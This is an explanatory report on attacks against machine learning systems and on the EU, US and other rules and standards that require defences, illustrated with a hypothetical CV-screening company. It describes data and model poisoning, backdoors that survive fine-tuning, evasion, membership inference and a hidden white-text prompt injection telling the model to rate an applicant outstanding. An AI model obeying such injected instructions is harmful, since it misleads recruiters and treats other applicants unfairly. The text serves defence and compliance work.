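# Security standards and regulation for machine learning systems, and the MLSecOps practices they require

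## How machine learning systems are attacked, and who writes the rules

A machine learning system is software that learns most of its behaviour from data, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Email providers use such systems to filter spam, and employers use them to sort job applications. An attacker can change what a system does without breaking into a computer, by tampering with the data it learns from or giving it a cleverly worded input. Most security rules predate this problem and cover it poorly. Standards bodies and regulators in Europe and the United States are now writing requirements specifically for machine learning systems. Engineers are developing a practice that would meet them, called MLSecOps, which builds security into every stage of making and running a system.

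### From data to a running model

The *model* at the centre of the system is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its *weights* are the numbers learned during *training*, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In training, an algorithm works through a large set of examples, the *data*, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many companies take a model someone else has trained and train it further on a smaller set of their own examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Inference* is the use of the finished model on new inputs.

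The example throughout is a hypothetical company that sells employers in the EU and the US a tool for screening job applications. Its engineers download a language model from a public repository and fine-tune it on past applications, each labeled with whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. The model scores each applicant's CV and cover letter, following hidden instructions that the company places before every application. After each round of hiring, the engineers add the new applications and the recruiters' decisions to the data and retrain the model.

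A machine learning system's lifecycle runs from design and data collection through training, testing, deployment and maintenance to retirement. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, divides it into nine stages in its guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from planning and design to continuous monitoring, and draws them as a loop. One of the nine is continuous training, in which new data triggers retraining, validation and redeployment. At the screening company, a CV that arrives in March can therefore help set the weights used to score other people's CVs in June.

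### Where each attack strikes

The usual names for the attacks come from a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

**Data poisoning** happens while the company gathers its training data. The attacker tampers with the data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a career-coaching firm has its strongest clients put the same odd phrase into their applications for several rounds. Recruiters invite many of them on merit. The retrained model comes to associate the phrase with invitations, and the firm can now sell the phrase to weak candidates. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as a clean-label backdoor, because the phrase triggers the wrong output wherever it appears and the firm never touches the labels. Clean-label attacks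 need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but far less access. With a corrupt recruiter's help, an attacker could also poison the scores of a single group, such as one college's graduates, and leave everyone else's scores looking normal.

Poisoning is hard because the attacker needs some control over the training process. In the documented cases, the systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, as the screening tool does. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to make it misclassify the family.

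**Model poisoning** is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others will build on. The company exposes itself to this attack when it downloads one. A stranger could upload a language model that works normally until a certain string of characters appears, then raises the score. Fine-tuning the model on clean data may not remove the tampering. Researchers have built "latent" backdoors that survive when the victim fine-tunes the last few layers on clean data, and Vassilev and colleagues call robustness to supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

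**Evasion** comes later, at inference. The attacker leaves the model alone and crafts an input that makes it give a wrong output. In the standard formulation the attacker starts from an input *x*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* for which the model *f* gives the output *t* that the attacker wants:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input affect the output most. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the results can estimate those changes, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, or can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the same altered inputs on the original. Text is harder to attack than images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and the CV must still make sense. But an applicant with a trial account could swap synonyms and reorder lines until a mediocre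 CV scored well.

Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one study of a commercial phishing page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The face recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people in masks. A company that tests its model only against mathematically sophisticated attacks will miss many of these simpler ones.

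**Prompt injection** also happens at inference, and it works only on models that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts instructions in the model's input, either directly or inside a document it reads, to change what it does. For example, an applicant can add a line to a CV in white type on a white background, telling the model to rate the candidate as outstanding. A recruiter can't see the line, but the model receives it together with the company's instructions. Language models have trouble separating instructions from data, as Help Net Security noted in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). During 2025 prompt injection went from an academic subject to a recurring cause of incidents in working products, and OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked it first among the risks of language models.

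**Confidentiality attacks** extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a model or its outputs. An employer that uses the tool might want to know whether one of its own staff has been applying elsewhere. A model usually has a lower loss on examples from its training data than on fresh ones, so a simple test, which researchers call membership inference, is to compute the loss on that person's application and conclude that it was in the training data if

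loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) < *τ*

where *y* is the label and *τ* a threshold, often the average loss on the training examples. A competitor might have a different aim: to send the tool thousands of CVs and train an imitation on the scores. Exact recovery of a model this way is impossible, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a rough equivalent would serve the competitor well enough, and would also give an applicant something to practise evasion on.

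### Why a patch rarely settles the matter

A flaw in conventional software is usually a mistake in a specific part of the code, and the vendor can remove it from every copy that installs an update. Some weaknesses in the screening tool can also be fixed in the ordinary way, such as a database of applications with no password or a bug in the program that opens CV files. NIST leaves these to traditional cybersecurity.

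The attacks above exploit what the model has learned, which isn't written in any line of code. No line gives the coaching firm's phrase its thirty points, for example. To remove the association, the engineers must first notice it, then either find the poisoned applications and retrain or try to prune it out of the weights. Vassilev and colleagues report the discouraging result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The coaching firm's phrase illustrates this, since it really did go along with good candidates.

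Defences against evasion have repeatedly failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. A few approaches have held up better. Engineers can train the model on correctly labelled adversarial inputs, or they can add random noise to the input and take the most likely prediction, which gives a provable guarantee against changes up to a certain size. Both approaches tend to reduce accuracy on unmodified inputs. Formal verification, which proves properties of the network mathematically, does not yet scale well.

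Differential privacy is a defence against membership inference with a mathematical guarantee. In its original form, it requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where the developer chooses ε. Small values protect privacy well but reduce accuracy, so practitioners often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which, taken alone, permits a factor of more than 300 million. Actual protection may be much better than this worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by attacking the model. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against a competitor imitating the model, since it protects only the data.

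In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, that no finite set of guardrails (the constraints that developers put on a model's behaviour) is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A developer who discovers a prompt that gets through can add a rule against it, but the enlarged set is still finite, so the theorem still applies.

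The proof shows only that a successful prompt exists. It doesn't show how to find one, and it doesn't rule out making the search very expensive. Vassilev therefore treats security as a matter of cost: "red teams" look for new attacks before outsiders find them, developers keep updating the guardrails, and operators plan to limit the damage and recover quickly after a successful attack. For the screening company, a filter for white text is worth having because it will stop the current trick, but the company should also budget for defending against new ones.

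### From DevOps to MLSecOps

Securing machine learning systems is continuous work, and software engineers already had a routine to adapt for it. OpenSSF traces that routine back to DevOps, which brought together the people who write software and the people who run it, and gave them automated pipelines for testing and releasing changes continuously. Releases became faster, but security often lagged because teams still treated it as a final checkpoint, while attackers targeted misconfigured cloud services and unvetted open-source packages.

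DevSecOps moved security earlier, into design, coding and testing. A typical measure is a scan that runs automatically on every change and flags third-party components with known flaws.

MLOps applied the DevOps approach to machine learning, where some of the problems were new. Teams had to track versions of their data as well as their code, make experiments reproducible, and retrain models whose accuracy declined as real-world data diverged from the training data.

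MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, as DevSecOps did to DevOps. At the screening company it would mean listing the likely attackers before collecting any data, checking the downloaded model before fine-tuning it, and examining each new batch of applications before it can alter the weights. OpenSSF sees an obstacle in that the data scientists and machine learning engineers who do this work know less about security, on average, than classic software developers do. Its guide is a proposal by people who build security tools, and its case rests mainly on the analogy with DevSecOps. The analogy works well for pipelines and software components but is weaker for the weights, because a scanner has no list of known flaws to check them against.

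### Four kinds of rule

The screening company has to adopt these engineering practices only if an outside body requires them, and how binding that requirement is depends on who issued it.

Legislatures make binding law, as do the authorities they empower to make rules. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, which classifies tools for screening job applicants as high-risk AI systems and sets strict requirements for them. In the US, Congress and the state legislatures can both pass such laws. A president's executive order is narrower, since it mainly directs federal agencies. EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an order of June 2, 2026 that instructs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences but offers AI developers only a voluntary framework for collaboration.

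A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that builds its product to it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow it has to show by other means that its product meets those requirements, so most companies have a strong reason to use the standard.

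Following voluntary guidelines brings no such legal benefit. NIST writes many of the influential ones, and bodies such as OWASP and OpenSSF write others. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy sets no legal standard and does not have the force of law.

Buyers set procurement conditions. A bank that wants the screening tool can refuse to sign until the company agrees to test it for prompt injection, and governments do the same on a larger scale. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, has sought comments on a draft clause for safeguarding AI data, according to a headline on the trade site that published Smith's *NIST Publishes Guidance for Mitigating Adversarial ML Threats* (2025). Such conditions can make a guideline binding. If the bank writes a NIST document's recommendations into its contract, the company must follow them.

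### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy exists to give terms for attacks a shared meaning. A contract clause that demands protection "against poisoning" is not much use if the bank and the company define the word differently. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was the first draft. The final edition followed in March 2025, and a new draft in November 2026.

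In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, which classify or score, from generative ones, which produce text or images. The screening tool is a generative model doing a predictive job, so its makers need both parts of the classification. Vassilev and colleagues then classify each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs or extract private information. For generative systems, it may also be misuse, which means getting round restrictions on harmful use. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing and work through the normal interface. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they are a harder test of a defence.

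Every attack also has an identifier, which a contract or a test report can cite.

| Attack | Where it strikes the screening company | What the attacker needs | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection, before each retraining | Control of some training examples | NISTAML.013; clean-label backdoor .021; targeted .024 |
| Model poisoning | Download of the pre-trained model | Control of the model or its code | NISTAML.051 |
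| Evasion | Inference | Control of an input, often with repeated queries | NISTAML.022; black-box .025 |
| Prompt injection | Inference | Text that reaches the model | NISTAML.018; indirect, through a document, .015 |
| Confidentiality attack | Inference | Queries to the model | Model extraction NISTAML.031; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035 |

NIST files the last row under "privacy", a term that in this field also covers the theft of a model's own secrets. "Confidentiality" is clearer and more common in security. The taxonomy has limits as a basis for rules. It is not presented as exhaustive, in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. It leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. A company can therefore learn from it what to call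 an attack and which defences exist, but not how much defence is enough.

The draft that NIST (2026) released on November 9, SP 2400-102e2026, focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or running commands. It adds a separate index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until December 18. If the screening tool only returns a score, a hidden line in a CV can at worst cause a wrong score. If the company also lets the tool send emails and book interviews, the same line might cause it to email every other candidate.

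The draft's announcement uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition uses "AI systems". On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order changes only the label. It keeps the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In federal documents, "super intelligence" therefore includes systems such as CV screeners, although the term normally means an intellect beyond any human's.

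The order does not apply to statutes, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. NIST has renamed current projects but not earlier publications. One of the renamed projects, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts existing security controls to AI. Anyone searching for US guidance now has to try both terms. The following sections use "AI" except in official titles.

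## Finding out which rules apply, and from when

The NIST taxonomy names the attacks a company's system may face but does not require the company to defend against them. Duties to defend the system come from the laws of the places where the company does business, its contracts with customers, and sometimes a regulator that supervises those customers. Answering five questions in order will identify most of these duties.

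1. Where do people buy or use the system? The company's own address matters little. Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, anyone who places an AI system on the EU market must comply, even from outside the EU. The Act also reaches foreign providers when someone uses their system's output in the EU.
2. What does the system do? The AI Act sorts systems by purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI that serves as a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, counts as high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment.
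3. What role does the company have? A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A model developer supplies the general-purpose model inside. Most of the AI Act's security duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider.
4. Does a government buy the system? Most of the binding American rules on AI security are conditions of government contracts.
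5. Does a sector regulator have a say? Banks and makers of medical devices must follow security rules of their own, and banks in particular pass them on to suppliers.

An employer that buys a screening tool becomes its provider if it puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the maker of a general office assistant has good reason to include this restriction in its terms.

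### What Article 15(5) requires

The main security rule for high-risk systems is Article 15(5) of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must hold up when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses in them to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", which the article does not define.

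Prompt injection is not on the list, but a provider would be unwise to treat it as exempt. A hidden line in a CV is an attempt to alter the system's output, which the general duty covers. It also fits the article's description of evasion, an input designed to make the model err. The general duty may not cover a corrupt recruiter who mislabels applications, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and the recruiter is an authorised user of the tool. The specific duty on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be, so on a natural reading it covers the recruiter's attack.

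The bigger difficulty is that the article doesn't define "appropriate" as a level of resilience that a test could confirm. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the provisions with machine learning research and found shortcomings that they want harmonised standards and new measurement methods to address. Until the Commission cites such standards, each provider has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate".

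Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a single test before release isn't enough. Providers of systems that continue to learn after sale must deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if recruiters tend to invite the applicants a hiring tool scores highly, and the company retrains the tool on those invitations, the tool learns partly from its own past scores.

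### When the EU requirements start

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, less than a week before the old date. The new dates are:

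- December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment;
- August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I.

These dates are fixed. The European Union's legislators told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but the text provides for no further delay if the Commission does not.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

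### Where the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". The term covers hardware and software, along with any remote data processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer built that processing or had it built. The Act applies whether or not the product uses AI.

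Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a piece of software depends largely on where the software runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under guidance the Commission published on July 27, 2026, software is covered only if users download, install or otherwise receive it to operate on their side. A service that runs on the vendor's servers and that customers use only through a browser is generally outside the Act. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* points out that the guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

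Online services can still fall under security law through Directive 2022/2555, usually called NIS2. It covers cloud services, including software sold as a service, if the provider is at least medium-sized (generally, 50 or more staff).

Some products are both high-risk AI systems and products with digital elements. To avoid duplicate proof of compliance, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act deems such a product to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The last condition matters most for machine learning, because it means that a manufacturer with well-patched software must still address data poisoning. Article 12 doesn't change the separate duties on accuracy and robustness.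 The Omnibus copied the Article 12 rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing its substance.

CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* gives December 11, 2027 as the date the Act applies in full, nine days after the AI Act's date for recruitment tools. The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. EU member states must also take a product's compliance into account when they procure it.

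### How American guidance becomes binding

No general US statute requires private companies to defend their models against poisoning or evasion. They have to follow NIST's voluntary guidance only where a law or contract requires it.

Federal agencies must apply the security controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53 to their own information systems. A company that sells an agency a cloud service will usually need authorisation under FedRAMP, a federal programme whose requirements are based on the same controls. A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rulebook, requires defence contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information according to Special Publication 800-171, whose second revision contains 110 requirements.

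State law can also give companies a legal reason to follow NIST's voluntary guidance. Under the Texas AI law that took effect on January 1, 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI.

The two 800-series publications were written for ordinary information systems. A contractor could encrypt its laptops, control access carefully, meet every other requirement in 800-171, and still train a model on poisoned data. Congress tried to close this gap for defence.

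### What Congress ordered for defence AI

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its AI security provisions are addressed to different parties, and a supplier that confuses the provisions may prepare for the wrong one.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) applies to the Pentagon itself. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address prompt injection, model tampering, model extraction, jailbreaks, data leakage, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in a saved model file. The Secretary also had to review current practice and report to Congress by August 31.

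*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for AI that the Department of Defense acquires, and directs the Secretary to amend the defense acquisition regulations (DFARS), "or take other similar action", so that contractors must follow it. The framework covers any entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. The protected technology includes source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that evaluates the system's trustworthiness.

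The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, in proportion to the damage that theft or tampering would do to national security. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of these protections against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress asked for a progress report within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework or the contract clause, so contractors don't yet know when their obligations will begin.

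Section 1532 bars the Department of Defense from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, subject to case-by-case waivers. In *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), WilmerHale interprets the section as barring contractors from using these tools as well.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act creates a team to oversee the assessment of AI models. The assessment framework is to include security requirements and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework.

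### What the Pentagon has done since

Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes as far as feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet the Pentagon's security requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore advised contractors in *CMMC for AI?* (January 2026) to expect the new rules in both DFARS and CMMC.

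On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have brought in outside assessors from November 10. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that small and medium-sized suppliers had found the scheme too costly, and that more than half of over 1,100 responses to a consultation favoured the pause. The assessors, who have an interest in the scheme continuing, asked how anyone would now prove that suppliers follow federal policy. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants to replace point-in-time checks with more continuous ones.

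Despite the suspension, contractors must still meet the second revision of 800-171, which the Defense Department enforces through self-assessments and some government assessments. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, cited the suspension in a signed deviation from its procurement rules (Department of War, 2026), so contracting staff are already working with the pause.

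The Pentagon's other publicly reported steps concern related subjects. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it promised contract language permitting "any lawful use" of AI systems (Inside Government Contracts, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). That language limits what suppliers can forbid and does little for security. Guidance that took effect on September 8 covers software written with AI's help (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In an October memo, it told acquisition leaders how to buy AI in line with the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

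No framework or contract clause under section 1513 appears to have been published by early December 2026, and Congress may add other rules before one is. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 8 proposal to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Section 1513 lets the department build on something other than CMMC, so the suspension doesn't excuse it from producing a framework, but it removes the most obvious starting point.

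### The UK, China and Singapore

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary, so the word "shall" in many of its provisions marks only what a company must do to claim that it follows the code. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has based a standard on the code, but complying with that standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission cites it for that purpose. British data protection law is binding and requires companies to secure personal data appropriately, whether or not a model is involved.

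China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are binding and have applied since August 15, 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not cover companies that use generative AI only internally. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, though a provider preparing a filing has good reason to follow it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added an article on AI, but it mostly commits the state to supporting AI and strengthening oversight.

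The Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, which Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published in October 2024, are voluntary. The country's financial regulator went somewhat further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The regulator's guidelines are not law either, but it considers how well an institution follows them when it judges that institution's risk, so banks have good reason to follow them.

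### Medical devices and finance

A sector's rules can take effect before general AI law, as they did for medical devices. Since March 2023, American law has required makers of internet-capable devices to include a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components in their applications for approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse an application without them. The statute doesn't mention machine learning, but the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices discusses data poisoning and evasion. FDA guidance is not binding, but an applicant who departs from it can expect questions.

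The EU's medical device laws are listed in Annex I of the AI Act, so Article 15 of the Act will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. The Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where manufacturers can rely on sector rules that give equal or better protection than the AI Act, so the exact division between sector rules and the AI Act is still unknown.

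The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires banks and insurers to manage the risks of their technology suppliers and to write security terms into contracts with them. Because DORA covers technology suppliers generally, it affects an AI supplier as soon as a bank becomes a customer.

### The screening company's answers

The job-screening company sells in the EU, so the AI Act applies to it wherever its offices are. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. Some systems on that list are exempt from the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk, for instance when they do only a narrow clerical task. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling.

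The company is the provider, since it builds the tool and sells it under its own name. Employers are deployers and must follow the company's instructions for use. Fine-tuning the downloaded model doesn't also make the company a model developer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the fine-tuning would generally have to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

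Under the European Union's amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. A company that downloaded such a model may therefore have to obtain a written agreement from a developer it has never spoken to. It is unclear whether a published licence and documentation would suffice. Breaches now carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

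The exemption for systems already on sale would cover the company's system only if its design did not change significantly after December 2, 2027. The AI Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The company retrains its model after every round of hiring, which may not meet that definition, but replacing the underlying model probably would. The exemption suits products that are no longer being improved, so this company would do better to plan for the December date.

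If employers use the tool only in a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply, though NIS2 may. If the company then releases a plug-in that employers install in their personnel software, the plug-in is a product with digital elements. The scoring on the company's servers counts as part of that product, because the plug-in can't work without it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required appropriate security for personal data since 2018. Job applications are personal data, so the company can't wait until 2027 to protect its training data from theft.

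In the US, the rules that apply depend mostly on the customers. NIST's guidance remains voluntary for private employers. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but these audits don't test security, so a model that passes may still follow a hidden instruction. A federal agency would probably expect FedRAMP authorisation, and a European bank would add the contract terms required by DORA.

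### A defence supplier's answers

A hypothetical firm in Ohio sells the US Army a model that predicts which truck parts will fail. The firm trains the model on Army maintenance records, hosts it on its own servers, and has no European customers. If it later sold the model to a European army, the AI Act still wouldn't apply, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

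The firm's role and its buyer determine most of the other rules that apply. The firm develops and hosts AI under a contract with the Pentagon, which makes it a covered entity under section 1513. A subcontractor that only labels the records has no contract with the department, so the definition doesn't cover it directly, though the firm would probably pass the terms on to it.

Today, if the maintenance records count as controlled unclassified information, the firm must meet 800-171 and assess itself. It should score itself accurately even while outside assessments are paused, since a false statement to the government can lead to liability under the False Claims Act. The firm must also check that its underlying model doesn't come from a banned developer. It can only prepare for section 1513, and a sensible start is to list what the law will protect, including the weights, the maintenance records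 and the evaluation software.

The ban may even affect the screening company. If the Ohio firm uses the screening tool to hire engineers, it has reason to ask which model the tool uses, and the screening company will need an answer.

| Rule | Who is bound | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, Annex III uses | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Binding | December 2, 2027 |
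| AI Act, Article 15, Annex I products | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Binding | August 2, 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of software and hardware products | Binding | Reporting since September 11, 2026; in full from December 11, 2027 |
| GDPR, security of personal data | Organisations that process personal data | Binding | Since May 25, 2018 |
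| DORA | EU financial firms, and suppliers through contracts | Binding | Since January 17, 2025 |
| NIST guidance on AI security | Nobody by default | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | No general date |
| NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information | Binding by contract | Now; outside assessments suspended July 13, 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1512 | The Pentagon | Binding | Policy due June 16, 2026; report due August 31, 2026 |
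| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1513 | The Pentagon now; its AI contractors once it acts | Binding on contractors only after a new clause or similar action | No deadline |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Binding, with waivers | Enacted December 18, 2025 |
| UK code of practice | Nobody | Voluntary | Published January 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Binding | Since August 15, 2023 |
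| Singapore's guidelines on securing AI | Nobody | Voluntary | Published October 2024 |
| US device security law | Makers of internet-capable medical devices | Binding | Since March 29, 2023 |

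## Choosing a set of controls

The AI Act requires the screening company to take "appropriate" measures against attack, but that word is too vague for engineers to build from. They need a set of controls, which are specific technical or organisational measures that each reduce a security risk. One control might be to give the retraining program an account that can read applications but can't edit them.

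Standards bodies offer three ways to choose a set of controls. ETSI has published a fixed baseline for all companies. NIST starts from its general catalogue of security controls and adapts those that help against attacks on AI. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act, ask each company to study its own system's risks and choose controls that address them. The resulting sets overlap a good deal, but some of the differences matter for a tool that reads strangers' CVs.

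### ETSI's fixed baseline

ETSI standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 13 principles divided into 72 provisions across five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5 | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 |
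| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 |

As with the British code, a company must meet every applicable "shall" to claim that it follows the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the company may decline without losing the claim. The 23 provisions that contain only "should" are concentrated in a few subjects. All six provisions on the supply chain contain "shall", but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring do.

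Most provisions also name who must act. Developers create or adapt a model, System Operators embed it in their infrastructure or maintain it, and Data Custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The screening company holds all three because it fine-tunes the model, runs it on its own servers and keeps the archive of past applications. Recruiters are End-users and have few duties, although ETSI requires them to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

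Job applicants are harder to place. ETSI defines its category "Affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, but an applicant whom the tool scores badly is directly affected. The wording is probably a mistake, and the company would do well to ignore it and include applicants in its plans for helping people after an incident.

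Three provisions show how the baseline works in practice.

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The screening company therefore can't rely on the test results that came with its downloaded model. Re-running the tests would reveal whether someone had swapped in an inferior model or the advertised scores were false. It probably wouldn't reveal a well-made backdoor, because the company doesn't know the trigger.

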